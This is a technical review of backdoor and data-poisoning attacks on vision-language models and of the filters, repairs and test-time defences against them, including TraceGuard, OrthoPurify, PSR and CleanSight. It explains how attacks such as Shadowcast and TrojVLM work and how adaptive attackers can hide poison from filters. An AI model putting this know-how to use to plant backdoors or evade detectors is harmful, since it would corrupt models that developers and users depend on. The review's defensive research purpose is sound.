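No confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a deployed VLM through its training data appears to be public. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper. They looked for signs of one by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures.

In Conceptual Captions, one domain matched the pattern, but its new owner was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 180 million pictures had changed by 2022. The researchers checked a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none appeared malicious.

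This search provides limited reassurance because it covered one route, included a close check of only a small fraction of the changed domains in LAION-400M, and ended in 2022. A backdoor could also go unnoticed for a long time, and outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial model's training data to look for the cause of a strange answer.

### Poisoning as protection or protest

Some people poison their own pictures. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago developed for artists who object to companies training image generators on their work. It alters a picture slightly, so that a generator trained on enough such pictures learns to associate their subject with something else. The method resembles Shadowcast's feature matching, but it targets image generators.

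In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose a way to protect private photographs. They consider someone who collects a person's photos from social media, captions them with the person's name, belongings and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on them. Anyone with another photo of that person could then ask the model who it shows.

The photo owner's defence is to alter the pictures before posting them. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between a picture's original features and its altered ones, both measured after the projector. Apart from a normalisation step and a tiny constant, the method minimises

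$$e^{\alpha c} - \beta\log\frac{1-c}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Both terms fall as $c$ falls, so the altered features move away from the original ones and towards their opposite. The limit on pixel changes is the same as in Shadowcast. A model trained on the altered photos links the person's name to these unusual features, and an ordinary photo of the same person no longer matches them. The aim is to stop the model from learning, so the photo owner doesn't need to choose a wrong answer for it to give.

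Miao and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with about 25 photos of each of ten people. The fine-tuned model gave correct identity information in 94.0 per cent of tests when no training photos were protected, and in 2.1 per cent when all of them were. When 80 per cent were protected, the rate was still 50.7 per cent. This is a serious limitation because most people already have unprotected photos online, including some that friends or employers posted.

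Someone who collects the photos can also try to remove the protection. Running the photos through a diffusion model before training raised the identification rate from 2.1 to 28.2 per cent, and heavy blurring raised it to 32.4 per cent. The protection also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but Miao and colleagues altered the photos separately for each model. A photo owner usually cannot know which model someone will train, and these tests do not show how well photos altered for one VLM would be protected against another.

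## Can poisoned examples be found before training?

A developer who removes poisoned examples before training doesn't have to repair the model later. These examples are hard to find because the developer doesn't know whether a dataset contains any, how many there are, or what the attacker wants the model to do.

### Inspection and image-text similarity

A careful reader should catch most dirty-label poison, but reading all 665,000 of LLaVA-1.5's training examples at ten seconds each would take about 1,850 hours. If 50 were poisoned, a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Even a complete review would miss clean-label pairs, because their text accurately describes the visible picture.

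One automatic check that takes little compute uses a public CLIP model to measure how similar each picture's features are to those of its text, then discards the pairs with the lowest scores. The publishers of LAION-400M filtered their pairs with CLIP. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested a similarity filter on 19 attack configurations. The filter caught 97 per cent of the poison in a patch backdoor whose captions did not match the pictures, but none of the poison in Shadowcast.

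Shadowcast's pairs scored slightly lower than clean ones on average, but too few fell into the lowest part of the range for a threshold to separate them. One likely reason is that the attacker alters the pixels to mislead a particular encoder, while the filter may use a different one that still represents the image mostly as a person would see it. The filter also missed 93 per cent of TrojVLM's poisoned examples. TrojVLM inserts a phrase into an otherwise correct answer, so most of the text still matches the picture.

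### Asking another model whether picture and label agree

A VLM can check a pair in more detail than a single similarity score can. In *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes questions that should have a known answer if the label is right. For a picture labelled "airplane", it might ask whether the object is designed to fly. A VLM answers these questions and two general ones, including a request to describe the picture. VDC discards the example if fewer than half of the answers agree with the label.

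On three sets of labelled photographs, VDC found between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of poisoned examples and wrongly discarded between 1.6 and 4.1 per cent of clean ones. On one of these sets, removing the flagged examples before training cut the average success rate of six backdoors from 98 to 1.6 per cent. The detection rate hardly changed when fewer examples were poisoned, because VDC checks each example separately.

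These tests used class labels of a word or two. A caption or a long answer contains many claims, and perhaps only one is false. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which included captions and VQA answers, VDC detected 47 per cent of the poison on average and discarded 23 per cent of the clean data. Against Shadowcast, it removed 14 per cent of the poison and 23 per cent of the clean examples, which is worse than random selection. Zhu and colleagues had warned that VDC does not suit clean-label attacks. They used InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023. A newer model should make fewer mistakes, but it would still miss poisoned examples whose captions are truthful.

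### Looking for isolated pictures

Poisoned examples may also stand out by their position among other examples. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) applies this idea to CLIP training data. The developer first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data. If some pictures carry a trigger, the model learns it strongly and places their features in a separate region. When 0.01 per cent of the data is poisoned, a poisoned picture in a random batch of 1,024 pairs is usually the only one, so its nearest neighbours are clean pictures that lie far away.

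One of the scores in the paper compares a picture's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of picture $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from a picture to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A picture in an ordinary neighbourhood scores about 1. A picture with a $d_k$ of 0.8 whose neighbours all have a $d_k$ of 0.4 scores 2 and looks suspicious.

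With one type of vision encoder, a randomly chosen poisoned picture scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97 per cent of the time for each of the ten attacks. With another type, the figure fell to 71 per cent for a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker puts the patch only on pictures whose captions already name the target. That backdoor worked only 19 per cent of the time.

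The researchers then removed the most isolated 10 per cent of Conceptual Captions and trained CLIP again. Most of the backdoors now succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. Some of the discarded pairs were useless anyway, such as placeholder images for pictures that were no longer available. Scoring the whole dataset takes about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, but the method also requires a full training run beforehand, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, and another afterwards.

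The search also found similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which appeared 798 times in Conceptual Captions and which nobody had planted. The researchers then looked for a pattern that would make CLIP connect any picture with that caption, and found one resembling the cake. It worked on more than 92 per cent of test pictures, both in their own model and in a publicly released one trained on a related dataset. Looking for such patterns can sometimes produce one that misleads a clean model, so the resemblance to the cake is stronger evidence of an accidental backdoor than the success rates are.

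The detector's near-perfect original results do not hold for every dataset. When Li and colleagues tested it on a patch backdoor, it found only 4.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. They used 100,000 pairs, compared with 2.3 million in the original experiments. The detector depends on a model that has learned to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, and a model trained on so little data may not have learned to do this.

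### Attention fixed on one spot

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same train-then-search approach to VLMs. Its method, BYE, is designed for companies that fine-tune models on data that customers upload. The company fine-tunes the VLM on the suspect data, then runs it on every training example and records how much attention the model gives to each part of the picture as it begins its answer.

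On a clean picture the attention is spread over several relevant regions. On a picture with a trigger patch, it tends to concentrate on the patch. Entropy measures the difference:

$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\log a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the share of attention on image patch $t$. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, perfectly even attention gives an entropy of 6.4. If four patches receive 90 per cent of the attention between them and the rest is spread evenly, the entropy drops to 2.2.

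BYE picks the layers where the entropies form two clearly separate groups, averages each example's entropy over those layers, and discards the examples in the lower-average group. The company then fine-tunes the original model on the remaining examples. Rong and colleagues report that this reduces attack success to nearly zero with little effect on ordinary performance.

The company therefore has to fine-tune the model twice and run all the data through it in between. It doesn't need any examples known to be clean, but the model must have learned the backdoor and the trigger must occupy a small area. A blended pattern covers the whole picture and Shadowcast has no trigger, so in both cases there is no obvious area for the model's attention to concentrate on.

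### What an effective poison set has to do

An attacker who knows what a filter looks for can try to hide it. TraceGuard, which appeared in September 2026, starts from a requirement the attacker cannot avoid, which is that a small number of poisoned examples must jointly change a model that also trains on far more clean ones.

Their joint influence depends on their gradients, which largely cancel if they point in different directions. For a single layer of the network, the agreement between the gradients of two examples $i$ and $j$ is a product:

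$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input for an example, and $\delta$ is the change in the layer's output that would most increase the loss. Poisons that teach the same answer should have similar $\delta$. If their $h$ is also similar, their gradients reinforce each other. An effective poison set should therefore contain related examples or recurring phrases, even if each image-text pair looks plausible by itself.

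The developer cannot calculate these gradients before training. TraceGuard instead looks for signs of such relationships in features from a public CLIP model. The mathematics does not guarantee that these signs will be visible, so Li and colleagues tested this by weakening five attacks while keeping the number of poisons fixed. As Shadowcast's success rose from 10 to 55 to 97 per cent, for example, its poisons moved further from the clean data on TraceGuard's measures. Different measures worked best for different attacks.

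### Neighbours and repeated phrases

One measure, neighbour support, checks whether a picture's text resembles the texts of similar pictures:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x^k(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

$N_x^k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ pictures most similar to picture $i$, and $e_y(y)$ is the feature vector of text $y$. TraceGuard uses ten neighbours, but this example uses three. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a low-fuel light has three other low-fuel lights as neighbours, and the similarities between its caption and theirs are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its support is 0.8. A Shadowcast photograph of the same light might have two check-engine lights and one low-fuel light as neighbours. If the caption similarities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, its support is 0.5, even though its caption is true.

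TraceGuard also measures support by finding examples with similar texts and comparing their pictures. Another measure, neighbour disagreement, searches from each example for similar pictures and then similar texts, repeats the search in the opposite order, and compares the results. It was the best measure for Shadowcast, catching 90 per cent of the poisoned examples at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of clean ones, compared with 17 per cent for support from similar pictures. A further measure records how much less similar an example's neighbours in one modality are in the other.

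Text-span frequency scores each example by the share of the corpus that contains its most common short phrase. A stock refusal or an advertisement repeated in many poisoned answers raises this score, but so does an ordinary phrase that appears in many captions.

Erasure gain helps to tell the two apart. It deletes each phrase $z$ in turn and records the largest increase in support:

$$E(i)=\max_z\big[S_{x\to y}^{-z}(i)-S_{x\to y}(i)\big]_+$$

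where $S^{-z}$ is the support without the phrase and the plus sign means that decreases count as zero. If an answer describes a red bus and ends with an advertisement, its support might be 0.5. Deleting the advertisement might raise it to 0.8, because the rest of the answer resembles the texts of other bus pictures. The erasure gain would then be 0.3.

### How agreement sets the threshold

These measures have different scales, so TraceGuard ranks the whole corpus by each one and combines the six rankings into five. An example gets one point for each ranking that places it in the top 10 per cent. A poisoned example should get more points than a clean but unusual picture, which might get one or two.

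The program chooses the ranking whose top examples best agree with the others, then decides how far down that ranking to cut. For each possible share $p$ of the corpus, it calculates the contrast $c$, the average score above the cut minus the average below it. Among cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$p\,(c-2)$$

Suppose the top 5 per cent of examples average 4 points and the rest average 0.32, a contrast of 3.68. The value is then 0.084. If extending the cut to 10 per cent reduces the contrast to 2.33, the value falls to 0.033, so the program chooses 5 per cent.

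The program then revises this first selection. If many of the selected examples share a phrase that is rare in the rest of the corpus, the program creates a candidate set for removal containing only the examples with that phrase, including any the first selection missed. It can also narrow the selection to a small group at the top of a ranking if the scores drop sharply below that group. On MP-Nav, a trigger-free attack similar to Shadowcast, these revisions and the final choice between the candidate sets raised the share of poison found from 5 to 100 per cent and cut the share of clean data removed from 20.1 to 4.4 per cent.

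On the researchers' H100 graphics cards, the scoring and selection take 30 to 55 minutes for a corpus of about 100,000 examples and roughly three to four hours for one of nearly 600,000.

### Results on 19 attack configurations

On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4 per cent of the poison and 5.4 per cent of the clean data, with the same settings for every attack. The table shows the share of poison each filter removed for selected attacks. Li and colleagues did not include BYE in this comparison.

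| Attack | Image-text similarity | VDC | Local density | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, false captions | 100.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Patch backdoor in CLIP | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100.0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 100.0% |
| TrojVLM | 6.6% | 18.4% | 4.3% | 100.0% |
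| BadSem | 13.2% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 99.2% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Clean data removed, average | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

When models were trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations. Discarding the same number of examples at random does not have this effect. For BadCLIP++, a backdoor in CLIP, random removal left the success rate at 89 per cent, while TraceGuard reduced it to about 4 per cent.

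The results for trigger-free poison are the most striking because the other filters did so badly on it. Shadowcast's success rate fell from 97 per cent to almost zero, and MP-Nav's fell from 94 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But the models' accuracy on ordinary tasks also fell, by 19 and 14 percentage points respectively. Accuracy fell just as far when the researchers removed only the poison, so the loss of clean data did not cause the drop. The poisoned examples have truthful captions, so they may have taught the models something useful for the accuracy test.

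ToxicTextCLIP is the worst of the six weaker cases. TraceGuard found 91 per cent of its poison, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94 per cent. In a separate run, removing only the detected poison left the success rate at 79 per cent, while removing all the poison cut it to 1.6 per cent. The 9 per cent or so that TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack, which fits the earlier evidence that the number of poisons often matters more than their share.

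TokenSwap, a backdoor that disrupts a model's understanding of how the parts of a scene fit together, still succeeded 39 per cent of the time in the main test but only 6 per cent in a second one. Results from single training runs like these can be unreliable. The remaining four cases, including BadCLIP++, all ended below 10 per cent.

Two of those four attacks reveal little about TraceGuard because they rarely worked even before filtering. CBV succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time before filtering and 6.8 per cent after it, far below the 85 per cent in its original paper. CorruptEncoder, an attack on image encoders, succeeded 0.02 per cent of the time before filtering. The test of the patch backdoor may also have been very small, because most of the reported changes in its success rate are multiples of 12.5 percentage points, as they would be with only eight test pictures.

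### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the TraceGuard filter works. When the attackers varied the wording of the poisoned text in BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, TraceGuard still found all the poison. Altering the pictures as well could hide almost all of BadCLIP++'s poison, but it also cut the attack's success rate, measured with no filter in place, from 87 to 8 per cent. This supports the idea that an attacker has to give up influence to hide.

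A third attack, on an image search system, does not fit that idea. Its trigger combines an ordinary word with slight pixel changes. After the attackers varied the wording, TraceGuard found 13 per cent of the poisoned examples instead of all of them, and the attack was no weaker on average. Its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6 to 16.5 per cent, although the results varied widely between training runs.

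The filter's results depend on which CLIP model it uses, even without an adaptive attacker. TraceGuard found all of Shadowcast's poison with the default model, but only 2 and 3 per cent with two other versions of CLIP. A fourth model found all the poison but also discarded half of the clean data, and a fifth matched the default. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which of these models would detect it.

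TraceGuard's detection rate also depends on the make-up of the corpus. In the main test, it found all of the BadCLIP++ poison, which made up about 0.3 per cent of the data, judging from the reported figures. When the researchers built new corpora with different amounts of the same poison, TraceGuard found none at any of the four rates below 5 per cent, while still discarding 10 per cent of the data. In mixtures of four attacks, it caught at least 90 per cent of the poison from three of them and almost none from the fourth.

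TraceGuard also removes clean data. It discarded 5 to 10 per cent of the data in clean corpora from a single source and 20 per cent of a clean mixture of four sources. In that mixture, it removed 41 per cent of the pairs from Conceptual Captions and 6 per cent of those from one part of COCO. Instruction-tuning sets usually combine many sources, so a filter like this could remove much of one source because it looks unusual beside the others.

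### Most of what a filter removes is clean

Even at its average accuracy, TraceGuard would mostly remove clean examples from a realistic dataset. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the data is poisoned. The share of removed examples that are poisoned is

$$\frac{0.984\times 0.001}{0.984\times 0.001+0.054\times 0.999}\approx 0.018$$

or about 1 in 56. In a set the size of LLaVA-1.5's, with 665 poisoned examples among 665,000, the filter would remove about 654 poisoned examples and 35,900 clean ones. If only 50 examples were poisoned, about 1 in 730 of the removed ones would be.

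Losing these clean examples may be acceptable to a developer who discards everything the filter selects. In the first case, about 11 poisoned examples would remain, fewer than the 50 or so that Shadowcast needed in a much smaller set. But the filter would be almost useless for identifying attackers, since nearly every contributor with removed examples would be innocent.

A developer could try to recover the clean data by having people review the 36,500 removed examples, which would take about 100 hours at ten seconds each. Reviewers would recognise many dirty-label poisons and could restore the harmless pairs, but they would probably restore Shadowcast's poisoned pairs as well.

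## Can a model be protected during training, repaired afterwards or guarded in use?

When poison gets past a filter such as TraceGuard or BYE, a developer can still limit its effect during training, repair the model afterwards, or check each input when the model is in use. Defences during training require control of the training run. Repairs don't, but they require a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning. Checking each input doesn't require that copy, but it slows the model down.

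### Limiting what fine-tuning can learn

A developer can make a backdoor harder to learn by adding a penalty to the training loss, a technique called regularisation. Xun and colleagues proposed one such method, RobustIT, in 2025. According to *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RobustIT regularises the fine-tuning of a VLM's adapter to reduce the effect of triggers.

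The earlier toy model of a trigger shows how regularisation in general can help. In that model, clean examples never reduced the trigger's weight $w$, which climbed to 6.8. Suppose a simple penalty shrinks $w$ by 1 per cent at every training step. Each poisoned example can still add as much as 1 to $w$, but the 99 clean steps that follow shrink $w$ by about 63 per cent, so it never exceeds about 1.6. By the end of training, the model gives the attacker's answer about 1 per cent of the time when the trigger is present, compared with 75 per cent without the penalty.

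Such a penalty affects useful features too. The model would give less weight to a road sign that appears in only 1 per cent of the clean pictures, so it would probably become less accurate on rare subjects. The developer also has to apply the penalty during fine-tuning, so anyone who downloads a finished model cannot use it. Liu and colleagues did not test RobustIT alongside their own method.

### Rewriting the training answers

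*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for a different kind of VLM, the multimodal diffusion language model. This model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called mask tokens, and fills them in over several rounds. Because it learns from partly masked text, it can also work when some of its image tokens are blank.

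The attacker in this work only supplies data. The developer has the whole training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, and has no other examples known to be clean. The method, DiSP, starts by fine-tuning the model on the poisoned set, which gives it the backdoor. It then goes through the same set again and scores every image token by how much the model's first prediction of the answer depends on it:

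$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between image token $i$ and a mask token, $J_i$ describes how the model's output responds to small changes in image token $i$, and $F$ weights those responses by how much they alter the predicted probabilities.

DiSP masks the highest-scoring tokens, has the model answer again and replaces the old answer with the new one. Suppose a poisoned example shows a street with a black patch in the corner, and its answer is a refusal. The tokens covering the patch score highly because the refusal depends on the patch. With those tokens masked, the model describes the street. DiSP does this for every example, clean or poisoned, then fine-tunes the model on the unmasked pictures with their new answers.

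The rewritten examples can undo a backdoor in a way that ordinary clean data cannot, because those made from poisoned examples show the trigger with a normal answer. In the toy model, each of these subtracts $p\,t$ from $w$.

Wan and colleagues tested DiSP on two diffusion models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa, training only the projector. They used 1,000 image descriptions for two of the attacker's targets and 500 pictures of dogs for the third. They poisoned 20 per cent of the data, except in the dog task on LaViDa, where they poisoned 40 per cent. MMMU is a broad benchmark of questions about images.

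| Model | Attacker's target | ASR before | ASR after | MMMU before | MMMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | Refusal | 98.5% | 1.0% | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| LLaDA-V | Added text | 92.5% | 0.5% | 49.6 | 49.2 |
| LLaDA-V | Dog called a boat | 94.5% | 0.5% | 47.2 | 47.6 |
| LaViDa | Refusal | 93.5% | 1.5% | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| LaViDa | Added text | 93.5% | 0.0% | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| LaViDa | Dog called a boat | 90.0% | 1.0% | 41.3 | 41.3 |

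The choice of which tokens to mask matters. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens or none, the attacks still succeeded at least 88 per cent of the time.

Their comparison with filtering is less convincing. They removed every poisoned example, as a perfect filter would, and trained LLaDA-V on the rest, yet the refusal backdoor still worked in 95 per cent of tests. A model never trained on the poisoned examples could not have learned that refusal, so they must have continued training from the backdoored weights. BYE restarts from the original weights, so a perfect filter would be enough to prevent the backdoor. DiSP's real advantage is that the developer doesn't have to identify the poisoned examples.

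However, the developer has to fine-tune the model twice and, in between, score and answer every training example. The model also generates the new answers without 30 per cent of the image tokens for LLaDA-V and 50 per cent for LaViDa. This did little harm with a small training set and a trainable projector, but it might do more harm with a large instruction set that has many questions about fine detail.

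### Removing part of the weight change

The buyer of a finished model usually has no training data to rewrite, but can fine-tune the model further on clean data. The results of this repair are unpredictable. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a blended trigger still worked in 93 per cent of tests after clean fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B for captioning. Liu and colleagues tried the same repair on the same model and kind of trigger, and reduced the trigger's success rate to zero. A small patch trigger still worked at least 98 per cent of the time in both studies.

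OrthoPurify, the repair proposed by Yang and colleagues, requires 64 clean examples and the model's weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. For each layer, it subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones to get the change, $\Delta W$. It then uses a standard decomposition to split $\Delta W$ into directions, each a combination of input features that the layer now treats differently, and keeps the ten strongest directions.

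Next, the defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the clean examples for only eight steps. Yang and colleagues call this copy "pseudo-benign". It is far from fully trained, but the main directions of its weight change settle early. After two steps, the suspect directions found using this copy were nearly the same as those found using a fully trained clean model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

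The defender then compares the two sets of directions. Suppose a layer has three input features. The suspect fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to the first and third, and the clean fine-tuning changed how it responds to the first and second. The first direction appears in both, so its angle is 0 degrees. The third is at 90 degrees to everything that the clean run changed. OrthoPurify treats any direction at more than 50 degrees as suspect and removes it:

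$$W' = W - \Delta W\,D D^\top$$

The matrix $D$ holds the suspect directions. The repaired layer responds to inputs along those directions exactly as it did before fine-tuning, and keeps the rest of the weight change. In the example, the layer keeps its new response to the first feature and returns to its old response to the third.

Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in both captioning and visual question answering. Removing the suspect directions cut the success rate of every attack to zero. A control experiment on LLaVA, with a small patch as the trigger, supports their explanation. Removing three suspect directions eliminated the backdoor. When they instead removed the three directions most like clean fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked 84 per cent of the time and the captions were damaged.

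The repair takes about 46 seconds on one consumer graphics card and does not slow the model's answers. Its effect on ordinary accuracy varies. TrojVLM had lowered LLaVA's captioning score to 107.7, and the repair raised it to 130.1. But the repair lowered LLaVA's VQA score from 70.2 to 61.4 after a VLOOD attack, and Qwen3-VL's from 84.2 to 80.0 after a patch attack.

Yang and colleagues applied OrthoPurify to clean models and found suspect directions in every one, so the method cannot be used to check whether a model is poisoned. Removing those directions lowered LLaVA's VQA score from 71.0 to 66.9 and slightly raised the scores in the other three tests. A buyer who repairs every model as a precaution would therefore sometimes make a clean model less accurate.

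A buyer may also lack clean examples similar to the suspect fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues tested this with a captioning model fine-tuned on COCO. The attack rate was zero in every case, so the table gives only the captioning scores.

| Clean examples | Patch attack | TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 121.5 | 107.7 |
| COCO, ordinary captions | 125.9 | 130.1 |
| Flickr30k, different photographs | 111.8 | 122.4 |
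| COCO, very short captions | 112.0 | 121.2 |
| VQAv2, short answers to questions | 119.3 | 108.6 |

Mismatched data therefore reduces the model's accuracy rather than its security. This is expected from how the method works, because a poor clean reference makes some of the model's useful learning look foreign.

The method also worked when the attacker had trained the whole of LLaVA. Against BadVision, which changes only the vision encoder, the attack rate fell from 96.9 to 6.8 per cent, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent on clean pictures. In every case, though, the defender needs a clean copy of the original weights, which doesn't exist if the poison entered before the first public release.

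### Restoring the most sensitive channels

Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), a repair method from Liu and colleagues, also starts from the original weights but changes whole channels. A channel is one of the numbers a layer outputs, together with the row of weights that produces it. PSR relies on Liu and colleagues' finding that small disturbances to the weights of LLaVA's projector raised the loss on clean examples more in backdoored projectors than in a clean one.

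To find the channels responsible, PSR multiplies each output $u_i$ by two temporary factors:

$$\tilde u_i = u_i\,\theta_i\,(1+\delta_i)$$

The score $\theta_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the disturbance $\delta_i$ is at most 1.6 per cent in either direction. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program first sets the disturbances to raise the loss on 256 clean examples, then adjusts the scores to lower it. Lowering a channel's score limits the damage its disturbance can do, so the most sensitive channels tend to end up with the lowest scores. PSR then discards the temporary factors and restores the original weights of the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of channels in each layer.

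PSR left an attack success rate of at most 1.7 per cent across the same two models, two tasks and six kinds of attack that Yang and colleagues used. Ordinary accuracy usually changed little. On Qwen3-VL captioning, PSR lowered the score from 127.7 to 123.0 after a blended attack and from 128.4 to 124.4 after a patch attack. The worst case was VLOOD on LLaVA's VQA task, where the attack had already reduced the score to 41.6 and PSR lowered it to 26.6.

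Some of this success doesn't depend on the scores. When Liu and colleagues restored the same number of randomly chosen channels, the patch attack's success rate on LLaVA captioning fell from 99.4 to 0.7 per cent, slightly lower than with PSR. A backdoor spread over many channels may stop working when enough of them return to normal. The scores mattered much more on Qwen3-VL captioning, where random restoration left success rates between 16 and 68 per cent.

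Restoring every channel removes the backdoor completely because it returns the projector to its original state, but it also discards everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL's captioning score dropped to 68.8 when every channel was restored, compared with at least 123 when PSR restored 30 per cent of them. A buyer who has the original model can do this without a special method, so a repair is worthwhile only if it preserves useful learning.

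PSR needs more clean data than OrthoPurify, and Liu and colleagues took that data from the task the model was meant to perform. They did not test clean data from another task or source. They also planted and repaired every backdoor in the projector or its equivalent, so their results provide little evidence about attacks on the language model or vision encoder.

### Watching the model's attention

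A company that cannot repair a model can check its inputs. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* introduces CleanSight, which looks for pictures that draw an unusual amount of attention away from the question. In the middle layers, a clean model normally gives the image tokens much less attention than the text. In backdoored LLaVA models, pictures containing the trigger reversed this pattern, and the extra attention was concentrated on the trigger.

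Attention in a VLM is split among many parallel units called heads. For each head $h$ in three middle layers $\ell$, CleanSight calculates

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}a_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j\in\text{question}}a_j^{\ell,h}}$$

where $a_j^{\ell,h}$ is the attention that the head gives to token $j$ as the model writes. It compares these ratios, collected in a vector $s$, with their means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ over 200 clean examples:

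$$d=\left\lVert\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

If one head usually has a ratio of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio of 1.5 is ten standard deviations above that and adds 100 to $d^2$. CleanSight flags an input when its $d$ is higher than that of 99 per cent of the clean examples, so it should wrongly flag about one ordinary picture in a hundred.

When CleanSight flags an input, it prunes every image token that received more than 0.0001 of any head's attention, so the model ignores those tokens from the next layer onwards. The threshold is so low that all of LLaVA's 576 image tokens would exceed it if a head spread about 6 per cent of its attention evenly over them. The model can still answer because earlier layers have already passed on some of the image's content. CleanSight needs the detection step because pruning every input lowered the VQA score in the patch test from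 62.6 to 52.5.

Blurring the image or cleaning it with a diffusion model was much less effective than CleanSight. On VQAv2, all six attacks still worked at least 98 per cent of the time after blurring, while CleanSight reduced the success rate to zero for five of them and to 3.1 per cent for TrojVLM. On three other datasets, no attack succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time against CleanSight. Removing a random 90 per cent of the image tokens did not weaken a patch backdoor at all, so the result depends on which tokens the method removes.

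The paper describes ordinary accuracy as almost unchanged, which is true of most but not all of its results. After VLOOD, LLaVA's score on OK-VQA fell from 66.5 to 53.3, and its captioning score on Flickr8k fell from 104.2 to 85.9. False alarms on about one picture in a hundred would not explain losses this large, so the detector may raise many more false alarms on some models than on others.

PurMM, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2026, also uses attention to neutralise triggers while the model is in use. Yang and colleagues compared it with CleanSight and OrthoPurify on the same poisoned LLaVA models for captioning:

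| Defence | Patch: ASR | TrojVLM: ASR | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100.0% | 1.5 seconds |
| PurMM | 0.0% | 50.0% | 4.7 seconds |
| CleanSight | 0.0% | 11.7% | 2.2 seconds |
| OrthoPurify | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5 seconds |

TrojVLM is harder for both test-time methods, probably because it inserts a phrase into an otherwise correct answer. The model still has to attend to the question and the rest of the picture, so the attention pattern looks more normal. CleanSight's original paper reported a rate of zero for TrojVLM on the same captioning dataset, but it poisoned half of the training data, whereas Yang and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent. Poisoning more of the data may leave a clearer attention pattern. The comparison covers only two attacks, both of which use a patch, and does not include ordinary accuracy for PurMM.

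Both methods need access to the attention inside the model, so the company that runs a VLM can apply them, but a customer who uses it through the company's website cannot.

### Whole-image triggers, varied answers and informed attackers

The three most broadly tested defences all cover VQA. The table gives each team's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2, before and after the defence. Each team poisoned its own models, so the starting scores differ.

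| Attack | OrthoPurify: ASR | OrthoPurify: VQA score | PSR: ASR | PSR: VQA score | CleanSight: ASR | CleanSight: VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 92.3 → 0 | 76.9 → 77.5 | 99.9 → 0.1 | 74.8 → 72.9 | 100 → 0 | 62.9 → 62.6 |
| Blended picture | 98.8 → 0 | 67.8 → 65.5 | 99.8 → 0.6 | 74.1 → 75.1 | 100 → 0 | 67.1 → 68.4 |
| TrojVLM | 99.8 → 0 | 75.4 → 76.7 | 99.9 → 0.1 | 74.1 → 74.4 | 100 → 3.1 | 68.4 → 65.5 |
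| VLOOD | 99.4 → 0 | 70.2 → 61.4 | 94.2 → 1.4 | 41.6 → 26.6 | 100 → 0 | 53.7 → 65.0 |

Wan and colleagues measure DiSP's effect on backdoors only in image captioning in their main experiments, and Yang and colleagues test PurMM only on captioning.

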